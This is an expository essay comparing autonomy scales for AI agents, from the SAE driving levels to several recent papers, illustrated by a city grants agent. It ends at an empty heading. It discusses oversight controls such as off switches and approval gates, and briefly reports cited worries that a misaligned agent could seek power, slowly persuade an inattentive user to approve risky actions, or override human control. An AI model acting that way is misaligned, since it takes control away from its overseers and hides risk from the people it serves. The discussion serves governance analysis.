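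A level 3 rating doesn't settle who has power, because it designates a person without establishing that she can do anything. The system determines when she must act. If she has only a few seconds and can't make sense of the scene, her power over the people on the road ahead is close to zero on Dahl's measure, even though the maker's instructions make her responsible for them. The caseworker with 2.4 minutes for a 24-minute file is in a similar position. How the law treats such drivers is a separate matter.

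J3016 also contains a less famous threshold that bears more directly on who can overrule whom. Up to level 3, the feature switches off immediately if the person asks. At levels 4 and 5, the system may delay. SAE International gives the example of a car in a fast, tightly spaced convoy. The car might leave the convoy before handing over control, because a person may not be able to drive safely so close to other cars. Some vehicles have no steering wheel, only a lever that a passenger can use to demand a stop. The driver hands over the driving task between levels 2 and 3, but she may keep her immediate veto until level 4.

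### Who and what the levels leave out

Social scientists who study automated driving argue more broadly that numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like a ladder. They say this encourages people to believe that more automation is always better, that it simply replaces human work, and that it will eventually remove people altogether. SAE warns against ranking the levels, but this does little to change that impression. Some engineers have found level 3 harder to build than level 4 because a level 3 system must be able to hand control back to a human driver.

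The SAE levels also don't show how much a vehicle depends on where it runs. Waymo's cars on public streets in Arizona and slow shuttles on separate tracks at Heathrow Airport have both been called "level 4", though they have little in common. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have run without drivers on board since 1987, on a line built to keep everything else out of their way. SAE International acknowledges that who does the driving and where the feature works are separate dimensions, which it combined for simplicity, and that some airport shuttles have been at level 4 for decades. A city that fences off a lane for driverless buses has done part of the work of automating them, but it has also taken the lane away from cyclists, and the bus's level doesn't show who made that decision.

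The SAE levels also make remote staff easy to overlook. Suppose a level 4 taxi stops in front of a large object. A remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed. Because the taxi still does its own steering and braking, SAE International counts this as assistance, not driving, and the level stays at 4. Yet the assistant decides whether the taxi moves, so her power over that trip is about as great as the caseworker's over a file she reads. The rating would be the same whether a company employed one assistant for every taxi or one for every hundred.

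People outside the car have no role in the scale. A pedestrian is an event for the driver or the system to detect, just as an applicant is a file on the caseworker's screen. Developers have begun to admit that their cars may work well only if pedestrians and cyclists behave more predictably. If a city then fined people for crossing in the wrong place, pedestrians would lose freedom of movement even though no feature's level had changed. The critics want descriptions of automated transport to cover such arrangements, as well as who pays, who benefits and who decides.

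SAE International defends J3016 as a vocabulary and says its levels are descriptive, not normative, and impose no requirements. One can say that a feature isn't level 4 because it sometimes needs a remote person to take over, but it doesn't follow that the feature is unsafe. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, credits it with giving engineers common terms and with expanding over time to recognize human roles. The 2021 edition defines remote assistants, remote drivers and the dispatchers who send out fleets.

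This answers the charge that SAE forgot these people, but a reader who learns only the level number learns nothing about them. The scale has had limited success as a vocabulary for the public. The carmakers' association Auto Innovators (2022) wrote to SAE about "persistent confusion among consumers and policymakers" over the difference between level 2 and the levels above it, especially what the person in the driver's seat has to do. *Levels of what?* (2021), which interviewed 20 people after they had tried systems at two levels on real roads, blames taxonomies like this one for designs that confuse users. Its sample is small, but the carmakers, who had strong commercial reasons to want a clear scale, saw the same problem.

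### What carries over from cars

The most useful part of SAE's method to borrow is the requirement to name a task, divide it up and state the conditions. Suppose the city wrote that, for applicants who have a payslip, the agent checks their income, decides and pays without supervision, and that any file it can't read goes to a caseworker the same day. Anyone could then see where the caseworker's job ends. For applicants without a payslip, the city might require her to supervise every decision, which resembles level 2. Under SAE's method, she would still count as the supervisor of files she never opens, just as a driver who neglects the road still counts as the driver. The rating would correctly describe her formal authority (the recognized right to decide) but not her real authority.

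Stopping also has different consequences outside driving. After a failure, a car that pulls over is usually less dangerous than one that keeps going, so engineers have a default that works in most emergencies. But a grant application that stops halfway leaves a family without the rent. Whoever lets it wait affects the family as surely as someone who refuses it, so a rating of the grants agent would have to specify who takes over a stalled application and by when.

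The scale doesn't settle who holds power once the driver no longer performs the task. The maker chooses a feature's level, operating conditions and characteristics before the car reaches the road. SAE International discourages loose use of the word "control", partly because saying that the driver lacks it can wrongly suggest that no human has any authority. For anyone who insists on the word, SAE recommends a rule from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, which is to describe the goals, inputs, processes and outputs as far as a human designer determines them, and then say which person or computer has authority over the rest. Under this rule, the instruction on missing documents in the grant case belongs to the builder, the income limit to the city, and the landlord's letter perhaps to the agent.

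## The levels proposed for AI agents

Driving is one task with known parts, so SAE could define its levels by who does each part. An AI agent may do tasks as different as answering questions and moving money, so researchers who write scales for agents have had to grade something else. Some grade the AI's role, some the model's share of control over the program, and some the role left to the user. In 2026 several added what an organisation permits or what an agent's actions can affect to their scales. Two raters using different scales can therefore agree on every fact about the grants agent and still give it different levels.

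### The AI's role, the program and the principal

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, graded AI mainly by capability, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than everybody). They added a separate scale of autonomy based on the AI's role:

- **0, no AI:** a person does everything.
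- **1, tool:** a person controls the task and automates small parts of it, for example with a grammar checker.
- **2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work, such as summarising documents, but only when someone asks.
- **3, collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals.
- **4, expert:** the AI leads, and the person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
- **5, agent:** the AI acts on its own.

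They argue that capability "unlocks" these levels but doesn't determine which one people use. Level 5 probably needs an AI that does better than 99 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, but people who have such an AI may still prefer a lower level. In a driving test, for example, the person has to drive even if the car can drive itself anywhere. Designers and users choose the level together, and safety is one of the things they consider.

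Morris and colleagues give misalignment and concentration of power as examples of risks at level 5. A misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers didn't want, might gain power at people's expense. Power could also become concentrated in a few people who use an AI that obeys them. The autonomy level would be 5 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell who gained power.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, propose five levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). The levels rank programs by how much the model, rather than code written by developers, controls what happens and when. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on the course of the program. At the second, the model chooses between paths that developers have written, such as "pay" and "refuse". At the third, it chooses which tool to use and what input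 to give it. At the fourth, a "multi-step agent" also decides what to do next and when to stop, so developers control only which tools exist. At the fifth, a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code.

The scale by Mitchell and colleagues is the only one of these early scales that counts what the designers contribute. They say that the levels rise as users give less input and developers write less code, but either can happen without the other. An old payroll program runs every month with nobody watching, yet it is at the lowest level because developers wrote every line. Coding agents write and run new code, which puts them at the top level under the scale's short description. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that such agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands. Mitchell and colleagues partly avoid this result elsewhere in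 their paper, where "fully autonomous" means writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints".

Code is also only one way designers control an agent. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) lists the others as standing instructions, permissions to use outside systems, and the "sandbox" that walls the agent off from everything else. The builder of the grants agent could write forty pages of instructions in plain English and very little code. Mitchell and colleagues' scale would put that agent near the top, no matter how closely it followed the instructions.

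Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapted the SAE levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as its "principal" dictates, to A.5, where it does everything without oversight or control. The principal is whoever directs the agent, usually a person or a group but sometimes another AI system. Autonomy is one of four dimensions in their profile of an agent, along with efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality (how many kinds of task it can do).

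The word "principal" is useful because a rater can apply it to the agent's builder and ask how independent the agent is of its designers. But the same action can fit two levels. When the grants agent checks an income limit, it does exactly what its instructions dictate, which fits A.0, and the builder sees none of the files, which fits A.5. The scale is based on the assumption that a principal who dictates what a system does also watches it work, but software designers often don't watch the systems they design.

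### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their levels by the role left to the user. For each level, they name that role and list the controls the user must have.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Controls the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request, and may suggest actions | Makes the plan; starts or approves every action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can take over the agent's work at any point; sees shared progress |
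| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Can give detailed feedback and request changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves such actions; can set in advance which ones need approval |
| L5 | Observer | Plans and does everything | Emergency off switch |

The level names in Feng and colleagues' scale are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the person, whereas Morris and colleagues use it for an AI that a person consults.

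One example illustrates all the levels. A user asks an agent for help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level.

At L1, the user decides to start with published reports and then look at data. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when she clicks a button, and offers to complete her code. At L2, the agent drafts a plan that she edits. She handles the hypotheses and data analysis herself and leaves the reading to the agent, which tells her when it hits a paywall. If it starts inventing references, she can take over the work.

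At L3, the agent plans the whole project and asks for her views. She can ask it to leave out the data until she has seen its research questions, and it will rewrite the plan, but she can't edit the work or take over. At L4, it shows her the plan only for information. Before it starts, she can list the actions that need her approval, such as logging in to a website. It then chooses the data sets, asks her for an access key if a tool needs one, and asks her to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. At L5, she gets a finished report with charts. She can read the agent's activity log along the way, but she can intervene only by switching everything off.

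The user therefore loses the ability to do the work herself between L2 and L3, her say over the plan between L3 and L4, and her veto between L4 and L5. The veto at L4 can give her very little control. In the example, she approves the bullet points, but the agent chooses the data without her, and that choice may determine what the report concludes. She could have put the data sets on her list only if she had known beforehand that they would matter.

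The off switch at L5 is a crude control. In the grant case, the caseworker could stop one wrongful refusal only by stopping everyone else's payments that week. Some products may not even have an off switch. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which uses Feng and colleagues' levels, found no documented way to stop four of its 30 agents, although those four run by themselves. For some business products, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment.

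The scale has become a common reference for agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for organisations to sort their own agents by risk, uses the five levels unchanged. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* put chat assistants at L1 to L3 and browser agents, which operate websites for the user, at L4 or L5. A single product could span most of the scale, with ordinary chat at L1 and a "deep research" mode at L3 to L5. Business agents were at L1 or L2 during setup and often at L3 to L5 once running.

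The split in business agents shows that an agent's level depends heavily on who counts as the user. The city employee who configures the grants agent, choosing each trigger and limit, might be an operator, while the caseworker who watches it run is close to an observer. Some business agents also start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes, so nobody makes the initial request that Feng and colleagues use to identify the user.

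### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit or a company. The developer would give it a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. They model the autonomy case on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a stated use. The body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for a better agent or a better argument. The tests might include an "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help the agent needs from a user.

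Other developers, and other agents, would know from the certificate what behaviour to expect. The certificate could also make risk assessments more precise. For example, a safety policy might treat an agent as dangerous if it can earn money by itself. That threshold would cover an L5 agent but not an L4 agent that needs only one click of approval to earn the same money, though the two are about equally risky.

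A certificate would hold for one set of technical specifications, including the model, the instructions and the tools, and for one operating environment. A change to any of these could invalidate it. If the builder of the grants agent changed the instruction on missing documents, turning 120 grants a week into refusals, the builder might have to apply for renewal even though the agent's level would stay the same. The builder would probably get it, because the certificate is about the caseworker's role, which would not have changed. If the city dismissed half its caseworkers, the certificate might not come up for renewal, because Feng and colleagues' examples of a changed environment are changes of software, such as a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard.

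### When the user is another agent

In this scheme the user can be an AI. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a person's medical question to a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the medical agent's user. They allow this so that the scale can cover systems of many agents, which is a sensible choice for an engineer who has to make those agents work together. A group made up only of L1 agents, for example, would do nothing until it received instructions.

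A low level may be no evidence of human control, because an agent's operator can be another agent. Suppose the vendor splits the grants agent in two. A managing agent decides each application and orders a checking agent to open particular records. The checking agent never acts without a command, so it is at L1, the level with the most user control, and could hold a certificate for that level. But its operator is the managing agent, which might be at L5. A city that bought ten such checking agents and one managing agent could truthfully report that ten of its eleven agents were at the lowest level of autonomy, even though no person took part in any decision.

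Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat this kind of hand-over as a way of raising autonomy, because a second agent does a job that a person would otherwise do. A rater can deal with the problem by following the chain of users to a human and rating the whole system against that person.

### Permission, reach and reversibility

Several papers in 2026 kept the idea of five levels and separated things that earlier scales had run together. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, give each agent two grades. Its capability runs from C1, a model that gives results when called, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. Its allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5:

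- **A1:** a person does the task and calls the agent for small parts of it.
- **A2:** the agent only advises.
- **A3:** the agent acts under supervision, and needs approval unless its actions are reversible or there is some other way to limit the damage.
- **A4:** people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5:** people set policies, and the agent makes the decisions.

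An agent's autonomy level can't exceed its capability level, so a C3 agent can be at A3 at most. The company then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lowers the agent by one level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent needs a new design.

ExxonMobil runs two of its agents one level below their capability levels. One finds and fills gaps in drilling sensor data. It is capable of C4 but works at A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but may only advise, at A2, because its conclusions are hard to check against an outside source and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be taken back once it is down a well.

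Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng and colleagues for defining five user roles without a procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what might follow from a mistake. The criticism is fair for a company deciding how far to trust an agent. The two-part grade also helps attribute power, because it records that somebody gave permission. At A5, Zheng and colleagues hold the organisation that delegated the authority accountable. But the permission shows an agent's nominal level, which can differ from its level in practice. An agent allowed only to advise might decide everything if the people it advises always agree with it. Zheng and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and warn that advice at A2 can make human decisions worse.

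Safin and Balta, of the Bavarian research institute fortiss, separate autonomy from the reach of an agent's actions. They adapt their autonomy levels, with small changes, from Feng and colleagues, and add five levels of "agency", meaning what the system can perceive and affect. At the lowest agency level, the model works only with text that someone gives it. At the next levels, it can use safe local tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to undo, such as a draft note in a case file. At the highest level, it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The autonomy level covers whether a person has to approve an action, which doesn't affect whether the action can be undone.

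Safin and Balta use the scales of autonomy and reach to compare designs for public offices. In one design, an official triggers each step and the agent updates the database or sends the formal notice, so the agent has great reach but little autonomy. In another, an agent scans new legislation all day and posts summaries for staff, so it has great autonomy but little reach. Safin and Balta consider both designs workable under strict legal requirements. An agent that files contracts from beginning to end and writes to the official record at every step has the most autonomy and reach, and faces the highest barriers.

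Reach is closer than autonomy to what Dahl measured, since an agent that can't affect anyone has no power, however independently it runs. But Safin and Balta's scale may rate agents that work through people too low. Suppose the grants agent could only read files and make recommendations, and the caseworkers followed all of them. It would be at the third of the five levels, as a read-only system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grades can account for such a case. They combine the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in, including "mediated" environments, where the agent changes the world through human intermediaries. An agent with an intermediate impact in a mediated environment gets E.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, the same as one with a small impact on physical objects. But an agent that pays out money by itself fits none of their environments well, since it needs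 no intermediary and touches no physical object.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, September 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, compares four scales of autonomy. Three are by Morris and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The fourth is newer. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published it in February 2026 in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the OECD's scale has four levels: the system only recommends, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no person involved. These are the main divisions of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, with the last one covering levels 7 to 10. Lassiter and Bent classify scales by whether they centre on the agent's tasks, the agent's role or the user's role, and none of the four centres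 on the designers.

### One agent on seven scales

The table places the grants agent at the level on each scale whose definition fits it best, with the caseworker as the user. The last column shows what happens if the city removes her "reverse" button.

| Scale | What it grades | Grants agent | Without the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4, expert | 5, agent |
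| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control of the program | Multi-step agent, fourth of five | No change |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from a principal, here the caseworker | A.4 | A.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | Between L4 and L5 | L5 |
| OECD | Whether a person approves or can object | Medium, third of four | High, fourth of four |
| Zheng and colleagues | What the organisation permits | A3 | A4 |
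| Safin and Balta | Human involvement and, separately, reach | L5 for autonomy, L5 for agency | No change |

No level on Feng and colleagues' scale fits the agent. At the approver level, an agent waits for the user before a consequential action, and this one doesn't. At the observer level, the user can't change any decision, and the caseworker can. The scale gives the most detailed account of the user's part, but unlike the ten levels and the OECD's four, it has no level for a user who can veto a decision by objecting in time. Safin and Balta's version of L5 does cover the caseworker, because their observer "monitors and can intervene". L5 therefore means a user with a veto in Safin and Balta's paper and a user without one in Feng and colleagues'.

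Removing the button changes the agent's level on five of the scales. It doesn't change the level on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because the program runs as before, or on Safin and Balta's, because the agent was already at the top level.

Sources also use the word "full" differently. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, although *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had put some products at L5 seven months earlier. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at their top level behaves as people would want and consults them when it should. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent never consults anyone, and such an agent is much easier to build. A browser agent that works without consulting its user until it has finished could therefore be at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but far below the top of Morris and colleagues' scale.

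None of the seven changes when the builder rewrites the instruction on missing documents. If the builder instead replaced the instructions with a fixed sequence of steps in code, the agent would drop from the fourth to the second of Mitchell and colleagues' levels. If the agent had always followed the instructions, every applicant would still get the same decision as before. The lower level would still correctly reflect that the agent could no longer depart from the sequence.

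### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a deliberate design decision. Their main support is the research example, in which one model with one set of tools appears at all five levels. If they are right, a high level is evidence both that the agent is independent of its user and that somebody had the power to make it so. For example, if the city removes the caseworker's button, it exercises power over her.

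The argument does not identify who decided how autonomous the agent would be. Feng and colleagues have developers in mind, Morris and colleagues say designers and users, and Zheng and colleagues leave the decision to the organisation that uses the agent. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer that takes a freely downloadable model, puts it in a program that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. The firm that trained that model would have had no part in the decision. A rater has to find out who could have set a different level.

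Osmond and Jego also reject the idea that autonomy comes in levels. They argue that the change happens all at once, when a program runs a model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the result instead of asking it for a single answer. In their view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while an older one in such a loop, with permission to change a database, has a great deal. They are right that the loop is an important threshold and that a model's sophistication is a poor guide to its agency. But the grants agent runs in a loop whether or not the caseworker has her button, so agents past the threshold still differ in ways worth grading.

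Designers have less control over an agent's level when the agent decides when to involve a person. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a fixed step, from an escalation, where the agent stops because it has judged that it should. Suppose the city wants the caseworker to approve difficult refusals. A checkpoint might send her every refusal of a family with small children, while escalation would send her the refusals the agent is unsure about. Escalation may miss the 50 applicants whose letters are in a database the agent never opened, because the agent has no reason to doubt those refusals. Both designs could count as L4. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that agents may find it hard to recognise consequential actions. They also say a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky ones. That agent would in practice have raised its own level without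 any designer choosing to raise it.

The main reply to the design-decision argument is that a choice to delegate can still give power away. For example, a parliament may choose to make its central bank independent, but the bank then sets interest rates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that full autonomy means the principal loses control, and they regard such autonomy as undesirable unless the agent is well aligned and tightly limited. Mitchell and colleagues oppose building fully autonomous agents partly because a system free to write and run its own code might override human control.

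Suppose that 50 applications a week depend on whether a landlord's letter is believable. The city's caseworkers used to approve 30 of them. The city now delegates these decisions to the agent, which also approves 30, but only 20 of those are ones the caseworkers would have approved. Ten people gain a grant and ten others lose one. By Dahl's measure, the city has power over these 20 people, because its decision to delegate changed what happened to them. But the city couldn't have predicted who would gain or lose a grant. Weber's definition requires an actor to carry out its own will, and by that definition the city decided who would judge the letters but not what happened to any of the 20. If the city had first tested the agent on old files and found that it was less likely to believe handwritten letters, delegating would have been a way of choosing the outcome.

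The reply is strong, then, when the delegating party can't predict the agent's decisions, and stronger still if that party can't take the task back. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a design that makes taking it back easy. The agent has a separate level for each skill. Promotion requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, while demotion happens automatically when the quality of the work falls. A city that used the grants agent in this way would let it make the decisions but could still take them back.

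To take the decisions back, the city also needs people to make them. At 24 minutes per file, reading 1,000 applications takes 400 hours, or a full week's work for ten caseworkers. If the city had let those caseworkers go, it could still lower the agent's autonomy level by changing one setting, but nobody would have time to read the applications.

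## Rating an agent's level in practice

Two raters using the same scale can still disagree about an agent's level if one reads its manual and the other watches it work. They will disagree less if they first write down which task they mean, which decisions it involves and who can intervene in each one.

### Recording who can do what

A rater starts with one task in one setting, which includes more than the model. *Trustworthy agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes four layers that together determine an agent's behaviour: the model, the harness (the program that runs the model and connects it to everything else), the tools and the environment. Engineers can adjust autonomy in the harness by task, tool and organisational policy, according to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how such systems are built. The grants agent might pay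 heating grants unsupervised but wait for approval on rent, so the rater has to specify which of the two the rating covers.

Next, the rater lists the decisions in the task, including any that people made before the agent started. For each one she records who may start it, change it, approve it and stop it. For the grants agent, the record might look like this:

| Decision | Who starts it | Who can change it | Who must approve it | Who can stop it | Nominal level |
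|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether other evidence can replace a missing document | Agent builder | Agent builder | Nobody | City, by suspending the agent | Not rated |
| Which records to open | Agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | 9 |
| Whether a landlord's letter is believable | Agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | 8 |
| Whether to grant or refuse | Agent | Caseworker | Nobody | Caseworker | 6 |
| Sending the money or letter | Agent | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | 7 |

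The levels come from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which suits single decisions. The first decision has no level because a person makes it. It still belongs in the record because it changes 120 grants a week, and a rater who listed only the agent's own decisions would miss it.

These permissions determine the nominal level, but the level in use depends on what happens during the week. The decision to grant or refuse is nominally level 6, but the caseworker opens only 100 files in time, and the other 900 decisions go out much as they would at level 7. The rater should report level 6 for a tenth of the decisions and level 7 for the rest, because an average of 6.9 describes none of them. The level in use also rises if a person approves everything as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers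 edit or reject a proposal, and checking the quality of a sample of their reviews.

Raters also need a rule for what counts as an intervention. *HERA* (2026), which tests an agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory, sets a strict rule. The operator hands over control with an agreed phrase, and any message she sends after that counts as an intervention, however minor, unless she is only resending a message because of an outage. The agent's active time excludes time it spends waiting for her. Otherwise, an agent that asked a question at 6 p.m. and got its answer at 9 a.m. the next day would seem to have worked alone for fifteen hours.

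Even with a clear rule, a single ratio can hide a lot. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agents for chemistry, suggests supplementing a level with the share of consequential decisions at which the agent has to stop for a person:

$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

The grants agent makes four such decisions per application and never has to stop, so its $R_H$ is 0. If the city required approval for refusals, and 300 of the 1,000 applications were refused, $R_H$ would be 300/4,000, or 0.075. $R_H$ is a reasonable way to compare two agents at the same level. But it counts only compulsory stops, so it would be 0 for the current agent with or without the caseworker's "reverse" button.

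### Ratings from published documents

The easiest evidence to get is what the maker has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows how much a rater can do with it. Seven of its authors filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, including a level on Feng and colleagues' scale from L1 to L5. They used only public information, such as manuals, websites, demonstrations and company policies. They opened accounts and looked at the products where they could, but ran no experiments, and for open-source agents they read the documentation and not the code. They also sent their drafts to the companies, four of which made substantive comments.

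The Index's levels, such as L4 to L5 for browser agents, are nominal. It rates business products at L1 to L2 during design and L3 to L5 once they are running. These ratings tend to be high because the annotators rated the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires approval for actions by default, but the Index rates agents made with it at L5 because an agent that starts automatically can run without approval. A customer who kept the default would have a less autonomous agent than the rating suggests.

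Some of the ratings are too wide to be of much use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is rated L1 to L4, which excludes only one of the five levels. It is close to a simple chatbot in its planning mode but takes many steps alone when the user turns on automatic approval. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, is rated L2 to L4, which extends below the range the Index reports for browser agents in general. The Index lists only two of its five browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, as giving users no way to be involved during a task. It is therefore better to look up a particular browser agent than to rely on the category.

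The Index doesn't report how well its annotators agreed about autonomy. Each annotator was responsible for particular fields, which should have made the levels consistent across agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The annotators found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, under 3 percent, and settled them by discussion. But many fields are plain facts, such as where a company is incorporated, and the 30 autonomy ratings could account for none of the 37 discrepancies or for most of them. Reviewing someone else's rating is also a weaker check than rating the agent independently.

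### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, did measure agreement between raters, using code instead of documents. Three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: what actions it can take, how tightly its environment confines it, whether its agents interact in a fixed order, when they consult a person, and what a user can see of their work. In the final ratings, eight of the ten could run arbitrary code and seven never consulted the user.

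They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the matches that raters would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of pairs of ratings that match, and $P_e$ is the share that would match if the raters picked at random but used each rating as often as they did. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Overall agreement was 0.64, which by convention is "substantial". Agreement was highest for the order of interactions (0.67), followed by consulting a person (0.65), the environment (0.60), what a user can see (0.47) and actions (0.30).

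The kappa of 0.30 for actions may make the raters' agreement look worse than it was. Eight applications ended up with "higher" and two with "middle". If the individual raters used the ratings in those proportions, two of them picking at random would match 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they actually matched about 78 percent of the time. The same calculation for consulting a person gives 84 percent. Neither percentage is precise, because there were only ten applications. Cihon and colleagues identify reasons for the disagreements. Developers can add tools from outside AutoGen, which makes it hard to see what an application can do, and a log that helps a developer fix errors may not help an ordinary user.

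Raters can also agree on a rating that misses whether the agent needs an answer before it continues. Under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent asks for human input after every step, which the scheme rates as the lowest autonomy. But a developer can add an automatic reply, so that the agent carries on if nobody answers in time. Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale separates these cases, putting an agent that waits for approval at level 5 and one that goes ahead unless a person stops it in time at level 6.

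An application may also involve a person in only one of its parts. In Dream Team and GraphRAG, two of the ten applications, one agent involves a person while the others work without one. In the final ratings for consulting a person, GraphRAG received the lowest autonomy level and Dream Team the highest.

Inspecting an agent's code costs little and can reveal a missing approval step before anyone runs the agent. Feng and colleagues regard inspection as preliminary because it can't show how the agent and its user behave together. Outsiders often can't inspect the code, since 23 of the 30 products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* are fully closed, but a city buying a grants agent can make access to the code a condition of the contract.

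### Assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues propose rating agents through an assisted evaluation, in which a user, either a person or another AI, is available to help the agent. The agent first works alone, and it is at L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold on all the main tasks. If it falls short, the user helps in the ways typical of L4, by approving and rejecting actions. If it still falls short, the user adds the help typical of L3, such as feedback and preferences, and so on down the scale until the agent reaches the threshold. The user logs this help, and the evaluator uses the log to assign the level.

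Suppose the city tests the grants agent on 200 old applications with known correct outcomes and sets the threshold at 95 percent.

| Round | What the user may do | Right outcomes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 164 | 82% |
| 2 | Approve or reject actions | 180 | 90% |
| 3 | Also give feedback and answer questions | 192 | 96% |

The agent passes in the third round, so it is at L3. The city could have saved a round by starting at L4 as its best guess and adding help when the agent failed.

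This result depends on both the threshold and the helper. The same agent would be at L4 with a threshold of 90 percent and at L5 with a threshold of 80 percent. A standby user who spends 24 minutes on each file will catch mistakes that the caseworker misses in 2.4 minutes, so the agent may need more help in the city's office than it seemed to need in the test.

A deeper problem is that the test measures capability, though its inventors define autonomy by an agent's design. An agent that succeeds alone in the first round is rated L5. If the grants agent did so, it would be rated L5 whether or not the caseworker had a "reverse" button, because the test measures how much help an agent needs, not how much control a user has. The test can also rate an agent too low. An agent that gets 40 percent of cases right might need constant help to pass, which would put it at L1 or L2 even if the city ran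 it with nobody watching.

If the evaluator left the agent's approval steps in place, the test would capture only some of the user's control. An agent built to wait for permission would finish nothing in the first round, so the result would reflect its compulsory approvals. But suppose a very capable agent must ask before every action, which is the kind of control that belongs to L1. It would pass in the second round, as soon as the user started clicking "approve", and be rated L4. The test would also still miss controls that a user may choose to exercise, such as taking over the work or reversing a decision.

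Autonomy is often confused with capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex kind of task on which its success rate passes a threshold, which is a measure of capability. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Assisted evaluation is still worth doing, as long as the rater records the result as a finding about capability. Before deciding how much to let its agent do, the city needs to know that the agent gets 18 percent of cases wrong when it works alone. That error rate helps the city decide what level the agent should have, but it isn't evidence of the agent's current level.

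*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) separates the two better by measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most $k$ human interventions each. An intervention is a person's approval of an action that the security policy doesn't clear automatically. With no limit on $k$, the share measures capability alone. With $k = 0$, it measures what the agent can finish without asking anyone or breaking the policy.

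Suppose a better grants agent gets 190 of the 200 test cases right, and the city then requires approval for refusals, which make up 60 of the 190. The share at $k = 0$ falls from 95 to 65 percent, while the share with no limit stays at 95. The agent is as capable as before, so the city's rule accounts for the whole fall. The measure treats every such action as approved, so it doesn't show how carefully a person would check.

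### Usage records

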